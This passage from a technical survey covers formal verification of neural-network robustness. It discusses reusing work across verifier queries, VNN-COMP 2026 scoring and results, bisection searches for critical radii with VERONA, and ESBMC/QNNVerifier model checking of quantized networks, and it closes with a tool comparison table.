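According to Elsaleh and colleagues, current verifiers discard what they learned in one query before starting the next. Their extension of Marabou keeps conflicts, but the calling program has to specify which earlier queries' conflicts are still valid. NeuralSAT already learns conflicts within a query, so it may be relatively easy to extend in the same way. SobolBox, which can report "safe" without a proof, stores its samples and estimated output ranges to save work in later runs.

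Restarting also takes time. Ladner and colleagues measured each tool's startup time on tiny networks and found 0.9 seconds for nnenum, 5.6 for α,β-CROWN and 10.9 for ACT, another entrant. A bisection that starts α,β-CROWN ten times would therefore spend about 56 seconds on startup. This hardly matters if each query takes ten minutes, but it could be most of the total time if the queries are easy.

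MIPVerify and MarabouOpt, the optimising version of Marabou, find ε* in one run, without repeated queries. Bosman and colleagues still chose repeated queries because this method works with any verifier, so the user can pick one that supports the network's layers. Neither MIPVerify nor Marabou entered the 2026 competition.

When a property fails, the exact analysis in the reachability tool NNV can construct the complete set of inputs in the region that violate it. The distance from the centre to the nearest of these inputs is ε*, so one run at a radius known to be unsafe could replace a search over radii. This would work only for networks small enough for exact analysis.

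VNN-LIB 2.0, the new version of the property format, makes it easier to write queries about several time steps of a controller, because a file can now apply the same network more than once. The user still has to choose the number of steps before writing the file. All 24 benchmarks in the competition's main track came in both versions, and the organisers want to use only version 2.0 next year.

### What the competition rewards

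In VNN-COMP, a correct answer earns the same points whether the tool takes one second or nearly the whole time limit, which averages about 147 seconds per instance. The organisers rescale the points for each benchmark so that the best tool scores 100.

α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2,344.0 of a possible 2,400 points and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances. Vibecheck, a new tool that its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 2,278.6 points and 3,108 solved instances. PyRAT scored 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT 1,725.5.

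These scores are a good guide for checking a fixed bound, but less so for searching. A verifier that can prove safety at 0.0078 but times out at 0.0080 gets no points if the file specifies 0.0080. In a search, the proof at 0.0078 would be a useful lower limit.

The competition also handles each query separately. If every query succeeds, bisection can settle the five radii for each image in the traffic-sign benchmark with at most three queries, but the competition runs and scores all five. It extends each tool's time limit to compensate for startup time, so loading the network only once gives no advantage.

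Developers can also tune their tools for each benchmark. The NNV team chooses its sequence of methods to suit the benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team publishes its competition version separately and recommends the main version for other uses. In a search, the difficulty changes from one query to the next, so settings that suit one radius may work poorly at another.

The results of one entrant, SuperSimple, suggest that simple methods can often provide the upper limit of a search, while a good lower limit needs a stronger verifier. SuperSimple runs a standard gradient-based attack and then computes estimates without any splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but completed only 544 proofs, 27% as many. The comparison is rough because SuperSimple ran on a machine without a graphics processor and gave 14 incorrect results.

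Future competitions may suit searches better. Ladner and colleagues list batch processing as one idea, which could let a tool load a network once for many queries. In the longer term, they aim to require a checkable proof for each "safe" answer. A search could then detect a wrong "safe" answer before raising its lower limit.

### Searching over radii with VERONA

VERONA is an open-source Python package that automates the search. Bosman and colleagues developed it to measure how critical radii vary across a network's inputs. The user supplies networks, images and a list of radii, and the package writes the property files, calls a verifier and saves each answer with its running time.

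The VERONA package itself contains only adversarial attacks, according to *VERONA*, ADA Research's introduction to it. Proofs require a plugin called auto-verify. ADA Research's *How to guides* list four supported verifiers: nnenum, α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval-BaB. Users can connect others by writing a function that takes an image and a radius and returns an answer. The same object handles every query in a search, so a custom verifier could keep conflicts in memory between calls.

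In their experiments, Bosman and colleagues used k-binary search, which runs k queries in parallel (k here is not a horizon). With k = 2 and limits of 0 and 0.3, it queries 0.1 and 0.2 at the same time. If 0.2 is found safe first, the search stops the query at 0.1, since that radius must be safe too. If 0.1 gives a counterexample first, it stops the one at 0.2.

The experiments used 12 MNIST networks, 200 possible radii from 0.001 to 0.399, and a limit of one hour per query. The table shows the results per image.

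| Queries in parallel | Average number of queries | Largest number of queries | Average processor time | Average waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 74 | 10,162 s | 9,781 s |
| 2 | 11.8 | 19 | 12,750 s | 6,717 s |
| 4 | 18.3 | 31 | 19,582 s | 5,574 s |
| 8 | 28.5 | 54 | 27,234 s | 4,433 s |
| 16 | 22.5 | 54 | 15,657 s | 5,878 s |

Running two queries at once cut the waiting time by 31% and used 25% more processor time. Running eight cut the waiting time by 55% but used 2.7 times as much processor time. Running 16 took longer than running eight, which Bosman and colleagues attribute to each query having a smaller share of memory. The radii were the same in all five settings.

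If every query succeeded, ordinary bisection would need at most eight queries for 200 radii. The average was 12.7 because some queries gave no answer. Across all settings, 3,432 of the 107,495 queries timed out and another 6,205 ran out of memory.

Running queries in parallel worked poorly with GPUs, so these experiments used a verifier that runs on CPUs. α,β-CROWN depends heavily on a GPU, so its users may find it more practical to run one query at a time.

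ADA Research's *API* includes a class for ordinary bisection. If a query gives no answer, the class removes that radius from the list and tries one next to it. With the 200 radii above, a timeout at 0.199 leads to a query at 0.201, and a timeout there leads to one at 0.197. If a wide band of radii is too hard, the search may use the full time limit on each radius. A rule like this could explain the search that took 74 queries. Elsaleh and colleagues' search leaves such a band sooner because it jumps to a point a quarter of the way up the gap.

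The class returns the largest radius with the answer "UNSAT" (safe) and the smallest with the answer "SAT" (counterexample). If no query finds a counterexample, it returns the largest radius left in the list as the second value, even though the network may be safe there. Users can detect this case by checking the saved answer for each radius.

If the user runs an attack instead of a verifier, the code records "UNSAT" whenever the attack fails. The largest "UNSAT" radius is then only the largest at which the attack found no counterexample, so the true ε* may be smaller. The smallest "SAT" radius is still a valid upper limit on ε* if the search found a counterexample.

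### Model checkers that read a network's code

ESBMC is a model checker for C programs. Engineers can use it to verify a network by checking the code that computes the network's output. They add an "assume" statement for the allowed inputs and an "assert" statement for the requirement. For the two-neuron network at ε = 0.3, they would assume that x1 and x2 lie between −0.3 and 0.3, and assert that y < 1.

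The main advantage of ESBMC is that it checks the arithmetic the program actually uses. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (Sena, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a small network whose output must be at least 2.7. For one input, exact arithmetic gives 2.745. If the program stores numbers with four bits before the binary point and six after it, the output is 2.6867, which violates the requirement.

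A model checker has to handle loops, and the usual method is to unwind them, which means replacing a loop with copies of its body. The bound is the number of iterations, and there are three common ways to choose it:

- With a fixed limit, the user sets the number of copies. A proof covers only runs that stay within that limit.
- With incremental unwinding, the checker starts with one copy and adds more until it finds a violation or shows that no run needs further iterations.
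- With k-induction, the checker also tries the induction step at each limit, as whiRL 2.0 does for time steps, so it can prove a property even for a loop that never ends.

A feed-forward network needs no search over this bound because its layer sizes fix the number of loop iterations in advance. Sena and colleagues write that network code contains no loops, but their sample code uses one to add up a neuron's weighted inputs. That loop runs once per input. One of their networks has 25 inputs and layers of 10, 4 and 5 neurons, so no such loop runs more than 25 times.

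Unwinding each loop 25 times therefore covers every run of that program. An incremental search would first try limits too low for the program to finish its sums and reach the final assertion. k-induction adds nothing, since there is never a 26th iteration. Sena and colleagues nevertheless used ESBMC's incremental option in their experiments.

The search is useful when the number of iterations is unknown or unlimited, as with a controller that runs until someone switches it off or a recurrent network that reads text of any length. In these cases, each iteration of the outer loop is one time step, and incremental unwinding is the same as whiRL 2.0's loop over horizons.

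Sena and colleagues also use "incremental" to describe how ESBMC can keep the solver's earlier deductions as it builds up the formula for a program, instead of starting again at each stage. This reuse happens while checking one program at one radius, and their experiments do not measure how much time it saves.

### ESBMC and QNNVerifier experiments

Sena and colleagues tested two very small networks, limiting each query to two hours. One classifies iris flowers from four measurements and has seven hidden neurons. The other is the 25-input network, which recognises vowels in 5-by-5-pixel images. For each flower species and vowel, they checked several fixed sizes of the input region.

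ESBMC's times for the letter A follow the pattern described earlier for other verifiers. With ranges of 10 and 20 brightness levels per pixel, it found no counterexample and took 7 and 177 seconds. With ranges of 40, 80 and 120 levels, it found a counterexample each time, taking 2,653, 1,916 and 1,358 seconds, so the slowest query was the first one after the answer changed.

These runs used Frama-C, a separate program that computes neuron ranges and adds them to the code as extra assumptions. With Frama-C, ESBMC finished all 27 iris queries in 10,997 seconds and 21 of the 25 vowel queries in 17,092 seconds. Without it, ESBMC finished 24 iris queries in 19,774 seconds and 19 vowel queries in 20,094 seconds.

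The answers are less reliable than the times. For the letter A with a range of 10, ESBMC found no counterexample with Frama-C but found one without it. The paper's results for the species *Iris virginica* are also inconsistent. For region sizes of 20% to 40%, one table reports no counterexample for queries that took 659 to 948 seconds, while another reports a counterexample for queries with the same times. The results therefore cannot show where the critical size lies.

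*QNNVerifier* (Song, Manino and colleagues, 2021) turns this method into a tool. It converts networks from common formats into C, runs Frama-C and then calls ESBMC, with a choice of incremental unwinding or k-induction. The user still writes the input ranges into the code by hand, so each new radius requires another run, though the tool can process several files in parallel.

They also tested the tool on the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks. It was faster than the version of Marabou available then and about as fast as Neurify, another verifier. Song and colleagues say these networks have six layers of 300 neurons each, but Ladner and colleagues say they have 300 neurons in total.

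Later tools have verified much larger networks that use limited-precision arithmetic. QVIP (2022) handles MNIST networks with 784 inputs. PyRAT accounts for floating-point rounding when it runs on a CPU. Neither ESBMC nor QNNVerifier entered the 2026 competition, but Edoardo Manino, who worked on both papers, helped organise it. He also contributed a benchmark of 100 networks built from logical formulas. The correct answers are known, so the benchmark can expose bugs in verifiers.

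### The tools compared

The table includes tools from earlier sections. The last column covers information that a tool carries from one query or time step to the next.

| Tool | Bound | Fixed or incremental | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT, nnenum | Radius or output threshold | Fixed; a search needs an outside script | None |
| α,β-CROWN, extended for Lyapunov functions | Levels of the function | Adjusts the levels during one run | Keeps proofs for finished boxes |
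| Marabou | Radius or output threshold | Fixed; a search needs an outside script | None in the standard version; conflicts in the extension |
| MarabouOpt | Radius or output threshold | Finds the critical bound in one run | Not needed |
| MIPVerify | Radius or output threshold | Fixed, or finds the critical bound in one run | Not needed when optimising |
| SobolBox | Radius or output threshold | Fixed; "safe" answers are not proofs | Samples and estimated output ranges |
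| QVIP | Radius, in whole numbers | Fixed, or sweep followed by bisection | Answers only |
| VERONA | Radius | Bisection over a list, using another verifier | Answers only |
| Reinfier | Numbers in the property; horizon | Bisection or sweep; raises the horizon step by step | Values from counterexamples |
| ESBMC, QNNVerifier | Loop iterations | Fixed limit, incremental unwinding or k-induction | Solver's deductions, within one program |
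| ESBMC, QNNVerifier | Radius | Fixed; the user edits the code | None |
| whiRL 2.0 | Horizon | Raises the horizon step by step, with k-induction | Not described |
| CLIPPER | Horizon | Fixed; computes each step in turn | Boxes from earlier steps |
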